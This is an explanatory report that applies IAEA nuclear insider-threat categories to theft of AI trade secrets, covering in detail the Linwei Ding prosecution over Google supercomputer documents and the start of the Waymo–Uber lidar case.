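# AI Trade Secret Theft and Model Leaks: Real Cases Classified by Type of Insider

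## The nuclear insider categories and how to apply them to an AI company

Much of the value of companies that build artificial intelligence and self-driving cars is in files, such as source code, hardware designs, notes on which training methods worked, and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a weights file can run the model. Since the mid-2010s, some people with authorized access to such material have taken it to new ventures or posted it publicly online, and companies and prosecutors have accused many more of doing so. The cases range from Waymo's 2017 lawsuit against Uber over self-driving technology to prosecutions still open in December 2026.

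This report classifies each known theft or leak by the nuclear insider category it fits. In nuclear security, an insider is a person with authorised access to a facility, its systems or its sensitive information who could commit or help a malicious act. Nuclear authorities divide insiders by what they knowingly do. Some help an attacker without realising it, some only pass on information, some act by stealth, and some are willing to use force. The division is useful for AI companies because the word "leak" covers very different conduct. An engineer might answer a rival's questions over dinner or copy a code repository at night, and these acts pose different security problems.

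### The design basis threat

The categories come from the way nuclear authorities plan protection. No plant can guard against every conceivable attacker, so the authorities write a description, called the design basis threat, of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. A 2021 guide to threat assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear security guidance, defines it as the attributes of the insiders and external adversaries who might attempt theft or sabotage. Engineers design and test the protection system against it.

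Government agencies first collect intelligence on threats, discard reports that are not credible, and judge which of an adversary's abilities matter for nuclear targets. They then write one or more design basis threats, which can differ between a research reactor and a shipment of spent fuel. Where the regulator sets goals rather than detailed rules, it passes the design basis threat to the plant's operator, who develops attack scenarios from it and builds a system to counter them. Some threats fall outside the design basis threat, and the state has to cover those in its own contingency plan. The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example of how often to review the whole set.

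In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, does this job. Its regulations have included design basis threats since 1979, and it expects plants to defend against them "with high assurance". The public text describes these threats only in general terms. According to the NRC's *Threat Assessment* page, the agency uses intelligence to decide how much protection is enough, and most of that analysis is not public.

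These documents cover insiders because insiders change what an attacking group can do. A group with a helper inside may not need to break through a door or guess where the valuable material is. The IAEA notes that an adversary may take a job or contract to gain access and exploit it later, and that staff may form a harmful intention after they start work. Its model design basis threat has a line for insider support, where officials enter "active or passive, and violent or non-violent". Other lines record the helper's position, such as security guard, maintenance technician or handler of nuclear material. For computer attacks, the options include an ordinary user, an administrator and an outside vendor.

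These entries are assumptions about an imaginary insider. An official who writes "active, non-violent" decides what that insider intends, and the plant prepares accordingly. When the same words describe a real engineer who has left with files, whoever applies them has to infer the intent from access logs, messages and testimony, and the engineer may dispute all of it.

### Insiders and their advantages

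The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, No. 8-G (Rev. 1) in the agency's Nuclear Security Series, has the fullest set of definitions. The agency published the guide in January 2020 to replace the 2008 edition. It is not binding on states.

The guide defines an adversary as anyone who performs or attempts a malicious act, and an external adversary as any adversary who is not an insider. An AI company's external adversaries could include a rival firm, a foreign state or a criminal group. Insiders are defined by what they could do, so every honest employee with access is an insider. The IAEA uses a separate term, "insider adversary", for those who knowingly do harm.

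The IAEA's definition also covers people who are not employees, such as vendors, contractors, inspectors and emergency crews. It counts remote computer access and access to sensitive information as well as physical access. An outside researcher whom a company allows to download its model weights is therefore an insider, even if they have never visited the company's offices.

Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Access means permission to enter areas, handle equipment or log in to systems. Authority means the power to carry out operations and sometimes to direct other staff. Knowledge means an understanding of the facility and its defences, which can range from slight to expert. One advantage can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager who has little access to the plant but can issue a counterfeit order to deliver material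 to an outside address.

Access, authority and knowledge all apply easily to an AI company. A researcher has access to a code repository, a team leader has authority to approve an exception to a security rule, and both know which results the company has not published. The company can end a person's access and authority on the day they resign by closing their account and removing their title, but the person keeps their knowledge.

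These advantages let an insider pick the weakest target and the best moment, and take their time. The IAEA describes insiders who falsify records so they can remove small amounts repeatedly, or who take amounts too small for the plant's instruments to detect.

The categories don't depend on motive. The guide lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion, alone or in combination, and any of them can motivate any kind of knowing conduct. An employee who copies files under blackmail falls in the same category as one who copies them for a signing bonus.

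### The four categories

An unwitting insider does not intend harm but is exploited by an adversary without knowing it. The IAEA gives the example of an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source, giving an attacker information or access. Because the definition requires an adversary, an employee who leaves a storage folder open to the internet by mistake becomes an unwitting insider only if somebody exploits the mistake.

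A passive insider knowingly gives another adversary information for use in a malicious act and takes no other part in it.

An active non-violent insider uses stealth or deceit to carry out the act or help someone else do so. This person might steal material, switch off or ignore an alarm, or open a door. Active insiders may also pass on information, so giving information does not by itself make someone passive.

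An active violent insider does the same things and is also willing to use physical force against people. The IAEA notes that someone may move from non-violent to violent as circumstances change. Because the test is force against people, a thief who breaks a lock is still non-violent.

The IAEA also predicts in the guide that passive insiders and active non-violent insiders will probably stop if there is a high probability that someone will identify them. The agency distinguishes identification from detection, since an active non-violent insider might accept the risk of setting off an alarm but probably not the risk of being identified. It makes no such prediction about violent insiders, and it cites no data for its prediction about the others. At an AI company, most access runs through named accounts, so an alert about a download usually includes a name. This makes the prediction more relevant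 there than at many nuclear plants. Only a comparison of actual cases can test whether insiders do stop.

Two further pairs of terms describe how an insider operates. An insider can act alone or in collusion, which means cooperating with another insider or an external adversary for an illegal or malicious purpose. A theft is abrupt if the insider takes the target, or a significant quantity of material, in a single act, and protracted if the insider repeatedly takes quantities that may be small, from one place or several.

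Protracted theft works in a nuclear plant because each removal can be smaller than the measurement error in the plant's accounts, so no single day's figures look wrong. The insider may carry each portion out immediately, or hide the portions inside the plant and remove them all together later. The IAEA counts both as protracted theft. An AI company can't detect copying by counting its files, because the originals are still there. It can look for the copying itself, but small, regular copying resembles ordinary work.

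### The wording of the US rule

American law has a shorter list, in the design basis threats of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). The online edition's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* (eCFR, current in July 2026) describes an armed group that attacks from outside with "knowledgeable inside assistance", which may be active, passive or both. The rule's examples of active help are to "facilitate entrance and exit, disable alarms and communications, participate in violent attack". Its only example of passive help is to "provide information". The rule uses the same wording for sabotage and for theft of nuclear material.

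The rule and the IAEA guide agree closely on the passive insider but differ elsewhere. The American "active" category covers both opening a door and joining a gunfight, which the IAEA separates. The rule's insider wording has no entry for someone tricked by an attacker. In section 73.1, "active" and "passive" describe help for an outside group. An insider who acts alone falls under a separate entry with no subdivisions, which reads in full "An internal threat." Because an employee can copy files without outside help, the IAEA's categories are more useful for an AI company. The American examples mainly help confirm where passive ends and active begins.

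The American wording looks stable for now. In June 2026 the commission proposed a large revision of its security regulations, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026), to carry out an executive order on reducing regulatory burden. The proposal does not change the insider wording of section 73.1. For power reactors, it would require a programme to monitor the trustworthiness of people with unescorted access and to limit the harm an insider "(active, passive, or both)" could do. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a separate reactor licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the commission had completed under the order.

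### When the information is the thing stolen

The nuclear categories fit an AI company badly in the case of the passive insider. In a nuclear plant, a passive insider might tell a thief when the guards change shift, but someone still has to steal the uranium, which may never happen. In an AI company, the information itself can be the target. If an engineer explains an unpublished training method to a competitor, the competitor has it without any further theft.

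The IAEA guide does not resolve this, although it recognises that thieves may target sensitive information as well as nuclear material. Its definition of a passive insider assumes that the information is used for a further malicious act in which the insider takes no part. When the disclosure is itself the malicious act, an insider who supplies the information also completes the theft.

A strict reader could resolve the conflict in two ways, but neither produces useful categories. The first is to count every disclosure as active because it completes a theft, in which case hardly anyone at an AI company could be passive. The second is to count every theft of information as passive because it transfers only information, which would put a person who secretly downloads a whole code repository in the same category as a person who talked too freely at a conference.

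In AI cases, therefore, secretly copying or removing files counts as active, and telling an adversary what one knows counts as passive.

The rule keeps the most important part of the IAEA's definition, stealth or deceit in carrying out the act. It also separates two of the insider's advantages: a person who tells uses knowledge, while a person who copies has to use access, which a company can restrict and record. The drawback is that the category no longer reflects the amount of damage. One well-informed person who explains the right idea may harm a company more than another who takes ten thousand routine files.

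| Category | In a nuclear plant | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting insider | Clicks a malicious link in a disguised email | Types a password into a false login page that a rival controls |
| Passive insider | Tells attackers when the guards change shift | Explains an unpublished training method to a competitor from memory |
| Active non-violent insider | Disables an alarm or removes material in secret | Copies source code to a personal account and hides the reason |
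| Active violent insider | Joins an armed attack | Threatens or assaults a colleague to reach a server |

Some conduct is hard to classify. An employee who sends a rival an internal document is active because the employee has copied a file, even though the employee might call it sharing information. Photographs of a screen also count as copies. Stealth does not require technical skill or a forbidden tool. An engineer who downloads files that the job permits but hides the purpose from the employer is using deceit.

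Other conduct falls outside the categories. A passive insider gives information to an adversary, which the IAEA defines as someone who performs or attempts a malicious act. A competitor who wants a stolen design is an adversary, but a journalist who asks about safety practices may not be. If the journalist is not, an employee who answers may have broken a confidentiality agreement without being a passive insider. A person who openly publishes a file is also hard to place, because the nuclear definitions are based on the assumption that a thief wants to keep the theft secret.

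### Trade secrets and the standing of the facts

Most public information about these cases comes from trade secret litigation. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A defendant can therefore argue that the method had already appeared in a published paper, or that the company left the file open to everyone on staff. A document marked "confidential" is not necessarily a trade secret, and publicly released weights are not trade secrets. Employees may also take their general skill and experience to a new job, and the two sides often dispute where an engineer's skill ends and the employer's secret begins.

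In the United States, the owner of a trade secret can bring a civil suit under state law or, since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, under federal law. The owner can sue the former employee, the new employer or both, and can ask for money, the return of the files, or an injunction, a court order that can bar someone from using the material. To win, the owner must show that its account is more likely true than not.

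The government can prosecute trade secret theft under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly took the secret. For ordinary theft of trade secrets, they must also prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. If the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, the charge is economic espionage and the maximum is fifteen years. The same downloads can lead to both a civil suit and a prosecution.

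Whether a case ended in a criminal conviction or a civil judgment affects its classification, because every category except the unwitting insider requires knowledge and intent. A conviction normally establishes both, but a civil judgment may not, because a company can be liable if it had reason to know that a new employee's material was stolen, even if nobody there knew.

Each claim about a case is therefore alleged, admitted, or found by a jury or judge. Civil complaints and indictments contain allegations, and an indictment shows only that a grand jury saw probable cause. A company's public explanation of why it dismissed someone is also an allegation. The facts remain alleged when a judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit at an early stage, because the judge assumes for the sake of argument that the complaint is true. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction decides only that the owner is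 likely to win. Most settlements do not establish whether the allegations are true.

An admission covers only what it states. A defendant may plead guilty to taking one file and deny everything else in the indictment, or may admit the downloads but dispute the reason for them. A finding is the strongest of the three, although a judge can set aside a jury's verdict and a higher court can reverse a judgment. One case often contains facts of all three kinds.

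The categories have no legal force of their own. The IAEA says its guide does not address anyone's legal responsibility. Calling someone an active non-violent insider based on an indictment means only that the allegations, if true, would fit that category.

### The questions in order

The definitions and the rule for information reduce to six questions. The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

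1. Did the person have authorised access? If not, the person is an external adversary, and the remaining questions apply only to any insider who helped. Contractors, vendors and outside researchers with permission all count as having access. For someone who has left the company, what matters is whether they had access when they took the material.

2. Did the person knowingly take part? If not, and an adversary exploited them, the person is an unwitting insider. If no adversary was involved, the event was an accident.

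3. Did the person only give information, or do something more? Telling an adversary what one knows is passive. Copying or removing files by stealth or deceit is active, and so is helping someone else to do it. A person who did both is active.

4. Did the person use force against people, or show a willingness to? If so, the active insider is violent, and otherwise non-violent.

5. Did the person act alone, or with whom? Cooperation with another insider or with an external adversary is collusion. A passive insider cannot act alone, since there has to be somebody to tell.

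6. Was the taking abrupt or protracted? One act is abrupt, even if the download runs for several hours. Repeated taking is protracted, including when the insider collects the files in a hidden folder and moves them out together at the end. The IAEA sets no number of days, so a few downloads close together can be hard to place. The question does not apply to a passive insider, who takes no files.

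In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company that designs AI chips photographs sixty pages of internal design notes on her screen over five weeks, a few pages each evening after her colleagues have gone. A manager at a rival firm has offered her a job and asked for the notes. She also tells him by phone, from memory, why her team abandoned an earlier design. Her employer finds out and sues her.

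She is an insider because she had permission to open the notes, and she is not an unwitting one because she knew what the rival wanted. Secretly photographing the notes is copying by stealth, which makes her an active insider even though she also made the telephone call. She used no force. She colluded with an external adversary, because the rival's manager asked for the material. Taking a few pages an evening for five weeks is protracted theft. If she had only made the telephone call, she would have been a passive insider.

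When the company files its suit, all of this is alleged. Suppose she then testifies that she took the photographs as a record of her own work and never sent them to anybody. She has now admitted the copying, but the collusion and the intent to do harm are still only alleged. Without that intent, she would not be an active insider.

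## Copying documents over many months while employed: Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied internal documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account for almost a year while he looked for work in China and prepared to start a company there. His conduct resembles that of the hypothetical chip designer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge acquitted him on the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place.

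In the surviving verdict, jurors found that Ding knowingly stole trade secrets and intended someone other than Google to profit. They made no separate finding on most of the surrounding detail, such as his dealings with recruiters and investors. That detail comes from the messages, computer logs and testimony that prosecutors presented.

### From notes to uploads

Google hired Ding in 2019. He signed an employment agreement that barred him from keeping confidential documents after he left and from taking on outside work that conflicted with Google's business. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he developed software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him permission to read confidential material about the hardware, the software that managed it and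 the models that ran on it. He had little authority despite this wide access, as The Wire China's account of the trial describes him as a mid-level engineer.

Ding took notes from his first day, using the Apple Notes application on his work laptop. They included a summary of a self-help book as well as text and screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website. On May 21, 2022, he converted 129 of the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He continued to upload files at intervals until May 2, 2023.

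Using Apple Notes made the copying harder to detect. Google logs transfers out of its network, and its monitoring software, WebProtect, checks for signs that a document is internal, such as the author's identifier or the folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting removed those signs. The uploads were also a tiny fraction of the six million uploads, downloads and similar events that Google's tracking software records each day.

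Prosecutors told the jury that Ding used this method to get around the monitoring. He had long taken notes in the same application, which could be a more innocent explanation for how the copying began, but it doesn't explain what he later did to conceal it.

### Two companies in China

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies in 2021 and early 2022, with little success, and then to Yuan Ye, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), a data security start-up. Ding and Yuan spoke by video in May 2022, the month of the first upload. In June, Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. From May through July, Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 that prosecutors later charged as trade secrets.

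Ding was in China from October 2022 to March 2023, while still a Google employee, and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He and Yuan planned a system to make thousands of AI chips work together as one computer, similar to what Ding's colleagues built at Google. Yuan named the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing". In April 2023 they pitched it to several venture capital firms, but none invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed technical explanation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), prosecutors argued that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for such details.

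Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April and seems to have parted from Yuan. By May 30 he was acting as chief executive of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and had applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese incubator that invests in startups. He gave as his reference a Google vice-president he had never met. Prosecutors said Ding had created an email account in the vice-president's name and used it to answer the incubator. They also said he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a scheduled phone call, although it is unclear whether the call took place.

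The incubator accepted him. In November 2023 he gave it seven percent of Zhisuan in return for investment and presented the company to investors in Beijing. That month he also circulated a document to colleagues that referred to their experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

### Discovery and arrest

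Google first noticed a problem in early December 2023, when Ding uploaded 66 files to a second personal account while he was again in China. Some contained information about Google staff, and the security team suspected that he planned to join a new employer and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a Google investigator, questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He stated in a signed affidavit that he had deleted all non-public Google information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

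The affidavit was false, because Ding still had the documents from 2022 and 2023 in the first account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so he did this after swearing that he had no copies left. By the time he resigned, he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

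Google learned about Zhisuan at the end of December, when an outsider whose identity is not public told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Logs from his laptop show that he deleted thousands of exported PDF files and emptied the trash folder about half an hour before Google locked the machine.

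Google referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024. Agents searched Ding's house the next day and his cloud accounts a week later. On March 5, a grand jury indicted him on four counts of trade secret theft. The following day, Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported his arrest in Newark, California.

### What the documents contained and how many there were

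The charged documents describe the hardware and software used to train AI models and contain no model weights. The February 2025 indictment sorts them into seven categories. Three cover the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designed for AI work: the components of the chip, the machines and systems built around it, and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and the software that connects them. The last two cover a custom Google network card (SmartNIC) and its software. The stolen material also described the cluster software, which assigns work to thousands of chips at once. The first indictment included a separate charge for that software.

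Ding's documents could at most have helped a rival build a supercomputer, and the rival would still have needed chips, money and engineers. Expert witnesses disagreed about how much the documents would have helped. The prosecution's experts testified that they would let a competitor skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. The two opinions are compatible, since documents can save a competitor years of work without being enough to copy the whole system.

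Published figures for the size of the theft range from 105 documents to 14,000 files, mainly because they count different things. Prosecutors put the total at more than 500 files in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and at more than 1,000 a year later. Both figures are minimums, so they are consistent with the exact total of 1,255 documents that the government gave at trial, as reported in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets*. Those documents totaled about 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives a figure of 14,000 files, which is almost certainly the page count mislabeled as files.

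| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the first personal account | Indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same account | Superseding indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything uploaded in 2022 and 2023 | Government's count at trial |
| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part charged as trade secrets | Government's count at trial |

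The jury may have accepted far fewer than 105 documents as trade secrets. Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents qualified. In a court filing summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), Ding's lawyers wrote that the jury did not find 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, which would leave 15. Their total exceeds the government's 105 by seven, possibly because they also counted each of the seven categories. This is the defence's figure, but it is consistent with the guilty verdicts because each count covered a whole category. The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets in all seven categories, but not necessarily that all 105 documents were secrets.

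### The colleague who scanned his badge

While Ding was in China in December 2023, Google's door records showed him at work in California. Investigators reviewed camera footage from the entrance to his building and found that another employee had scanned his badge. The Justice Department's superseding indictment dates the scans to December 4, 6 and 8. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* quotes the first indictment, in which the employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would seem to be working from his office.

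The employee, who was Ding's intern, testified at the trial that Ding had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a start-up. She added that it was not unusual for employees to scan badges for one another after Google began requiring office attendance in 2023.

She knew that the scans created a false record, and the request showed that Ding wanted to hide an absence. If her testimony is accurate, she knowingly helped him evade an attendance rule but did not know that she was also helping him conceal his whereabouts while he stole documents for a rival business, which makes her an unwitting insider. If she had known about the theft and the start-up, the same three scans would have made her an active non-violent insider in collusion with Ding. Neither indictment charges her, and the verdict did not depend on what she knew, so the classification rests on her own account.

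The badge scans concealed Ding's whereabouts during his last weeks at Google. They did not help him copy the charged documents, which he had uploaded by the spring. Google should have caught the deception, because it had an automatic alert for when an employee's account logs in from one place while their badge opens a door in another. The company did not flag the mismatch, according to The Wire China.

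### The trial

Ding pleaded not guilty, and the trial began on January 12, 2026. Prosecutors linked the timing of the uploads to his career moves. He took about 50 of the charged documents in 2022 as he joined Rongshu, and a second batch in 2023 as he worked on the new company. Prosecutors told the jury that he was free to leave Google and start a business in China, but not to build it on Google's technology.

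Ding's lawyers admitted that he had taken notes and started a company, but denied any connection between the two. They said the notes were personal records that helped him remember his own work. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or even opened them after uploading them.

The defence also argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect them. The indictment alleged that Google limited access to staff whose duties required it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the defence replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, and one item marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. Google had also described some of the technology in public patents.

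The jury deliberated for about three hours and on January 29 found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Miller (2026) reported in *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken* that jurors said afterwards they had relied on the kind of information he took and how he took it. They could convict him without any transfer of the information because the theft statute covers unauthorised copying by someone with the necessary intent, even if the person never uses the copies. The false affidavit, the badge scans and the deletions made it hard to believe that the copies were ordinary work notes.

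The jurors did not hear what Ding told the FBI on the day of the search. The judge excluded the interview because agents had questioned him without reading him his rights, when he could reasonably have believed he was not free to leave. In the interview, Ding said that he took notes on confidential material only for his career and had not tried to sell anything. His lawyers took a similar position at trial, admitting the copying but denying the alleged purpose.

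Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Later that month the judge upheld the theft convictions. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets. He left the espionage counts for a later decision.

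### What economic espionage requires beyond theft

The February 2025 indictment added the seven espionage counts, which covered the same secrets as the seven theft counts and nearly a year of the same uploads. The two crimes differ in the intent prosecutors must prove. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which means an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. They do not have to prove the economic benefit or the harm to the owner that matter in a theft case.

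Ding had tried to have the espionage counts dismissed before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Judge Chhabria ruled that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, but that the benefit has to be to the government, whether economic, reputational, strategic or tactical. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that he distinguished benefiting the government from helping China as a country or making money from an opportunity that its government had created. He let the charges proceed mainly because Zhisuan had allegedly planned to provide services to public universities and city governments.

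Much evidence of such plans came out at the trial. In November 2023 Ding wrote to the head of the incubator MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if MiraclePlus took part. He met officials of a government-sponsored development zone in Chongqing. His slides listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry's research institute as prospective customers. He also applied to a government recruitment programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

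All of this happened in the last months of 2023, but the charged uploads ended in April. A defendant must have the required intent when he commits the crime, so prosecutors needed to connect the two periods. They tried to do so in two ways.

Prosecutors first argued that if Ding sought state partners in the autumn, the jury could infer that he had probably planned to do so when he took the files. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called this "too great a leap". Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* describes a second hearing in June, where one prosecutor maintained that Ding could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022. The messages shown at trial give little support for so early a date, since Ding was looking for a job in 2022 and for private investors in early 2023.

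The prosecutors' other argument was that Ding stole the files again in December 2023, when he downloaded them to his own computer. By then he was certainly dealing with state bodies. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same documents twice by moving them from one storage medium to another. He added that the government had not presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

On August 20, 2026, the judge acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He said no evidence showed that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*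 (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge called this a rare case of a jury convicting without sufficient evidence on one element of the crime.

The ruling concerns what Ding intended when he took the documents, and it does not deny that he courted state-owned companies. Its outcome on intent is close to the government's original theory. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced his arrest in 2024, it said that he was secretly working to enrich himself and two companies based in China. An FBI official said that he had stolen on behalf of China's government, but only after the 2026 verdict.

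### Sentence and appeal

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports conflict on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives $25,000.

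Prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict, because a higher court can restore the verdict without a second trial. They would have to persuade the higher court that a reasonable jury could have found the required intent. The Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal when The Next Web published *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* in August, shortly before the sentencing.

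### Ding's category

Ding was an active non-violent insider because he had authorised access and copied documents secretly, without using force. The jury found that he had the knowledge and intent the category requires, and the judge upheld that finding, so the classification does not depend on unproven allegations.

Ding's theft was protracted, since he repeatedly took different documents over almost a year. It combined the IAEA's two methods, because he accumulated notes on his work laptop and then uploaded them in batches. The last of these uploads came almost eight months before he resigned.

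It is harder to say whether Ding colluded with anyone. His company, Zhisuan, stood to gain from the theft, but that alone does not make it a second party. A founder who takes documents for his own company is acting for himself, and Zhisuan did not yet exist for most of the period when Ding was uploading files. If taking files for one's own start-up counted as collusion, the term would cover almost every engineer who did so and would no longer distinguish people who act alone from people with outside help.

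Yuan is a more plausible partner. He ran an outside company and wanted what Ding knew, and according to the judge's June order, Ding was forming Zhisuan with a business partner in China. In August 2022 Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma and asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding suggested waiting until he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the rules covered the documents, but not what a person knew after leaving the job. If Ding had briefed the team from memory while he still worked at Google, he would have acted as a passive insider in addition to copying documents.

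The exchange does not show that Yuan knew about the uploads, and he could have planned a business with Ding without planning a theft. The indictment names Ding as the only defendant and contains no conspiracy charge. Based on the proven facts, Ding acted alone. Collusion with Yuan remains possible, but no court has examined it.

No court has found that Ding worked with a foreign government, and an appeal on the espionage counts would be unlikely to change that. The statute does not require a foreign government to take part in the theft, so restored convictions would establish whom Ding meant to benefit, but not that anyone in the Chinese government worked with him.

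## A senior engineer's bulk download before founding a rival: Waymo and Uber

Anthony Levandowski took about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project in a single day, much faster than Linwei Ding, who copied about 1,255 documents over almost a year. Levandowski had helped found the project in 2009 and ran the team that designed its laser sensors. He downloaded the files in December 2015, resigned in January 2016, and sold his new company, Otto, to Uber for about $680 million that August. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016 and sued Uber two months later. The companies settled in 2018. In the criminal case that followed, Levandowski admitted the December 2015 download but pleaded guilty to stealing only one file, which was not part of it.

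### The download

Levandowski's team worked on lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and measures their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. Most self-driving companies bought their lidar from suppliers, but Google designed its own. It kept the circuit board drawings and other hardware designs on a server called SVN. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 indictment, engineers had to email the server's administrator for a username and password.

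On December 3, 2015, Levandowski used his work laptop to search Google's internal website for instructions on logging in to the SVN server. On December 11, he installed the program needed to access it and downloaded more than 14,000 files. Waymo's *Complaint* (2017) put the download at 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes on lidar, with specifications for every generation of the project's lidar circuit boards. He had to look up the login and install the program, so he probably did not use the server in his daily work, which makes a routine reason for the download less likely.

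On December 14 he attached an SD card to his work laptop for about eight hours. Prosecutors alleged that he moved the files to his personal laptop that day. He could have used the card to transfer them. On December 18 he installed a new operating system on the work laptop, which wiped it. According to Waymo, he used the machine for a few minutes afterwards and never again.

He also took files more gradually from Google Drive, where the project kept presentations, spreadsheets and other documents. Prosecutors said he downloaded at least 20 of them to his personal laptop between October 2015 and January 2016, including instructions for calibrating the sensors. The last download they charged was on January 11, 2016. He resigned without notice on January 27.

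Prosecutors alleged that in 2012 Levandowski helped set up a lidar company, Odin Wave, without telling Google. By 2015 the company, renamed Tyto, was trying to sell its technology to self-driving companies, including Uber. Otto later bought Tyto.

### Ten months to discovery

Waymo searched its logs before a lidar supplier sent it an email by mistake, according to Judge William Alsup's ruling on Waymo's request for a preliminary injunction (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion*, 2017). Waymo's announcement of its lawsuit (Waymo, 2017) gives the impression that the email prompted the search, because it describes the email before the downloads.

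Google became suspicious in the summer of 2016, after several employees left abruptly to join Levandowski. It looked into their departures, and around October a forensic engineer, Gary Brown, discovered the downloads. On December 13, staff at Gorilla Circuits, which made lidar components for Waymo, accidentally included a Waymo employee on an email about work for Uber. The subject line was "OTTO FILES", and the attached drawings showed a circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. Waymo's *First Amended Complaint* (2017) presents these events in the same order as the judge.

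Google therefore took about ten months to discover the theft, about half as long as it later took to find Ding's first upload. The email arrived a year and two days after the download. Waymo sued on February 23, 2017, more than 14 months after the download.

The email mattered because its drawings suggested that Uber was using the designs, while the downloads showed only that Levandowski had taken them. Waymo then asked officials in Nevada, where Otto had tested vehicles, for public records. On February 9 it received a document in which Otto described a custom 64-laser lidar built in-house. Waymo sued two weeks later.

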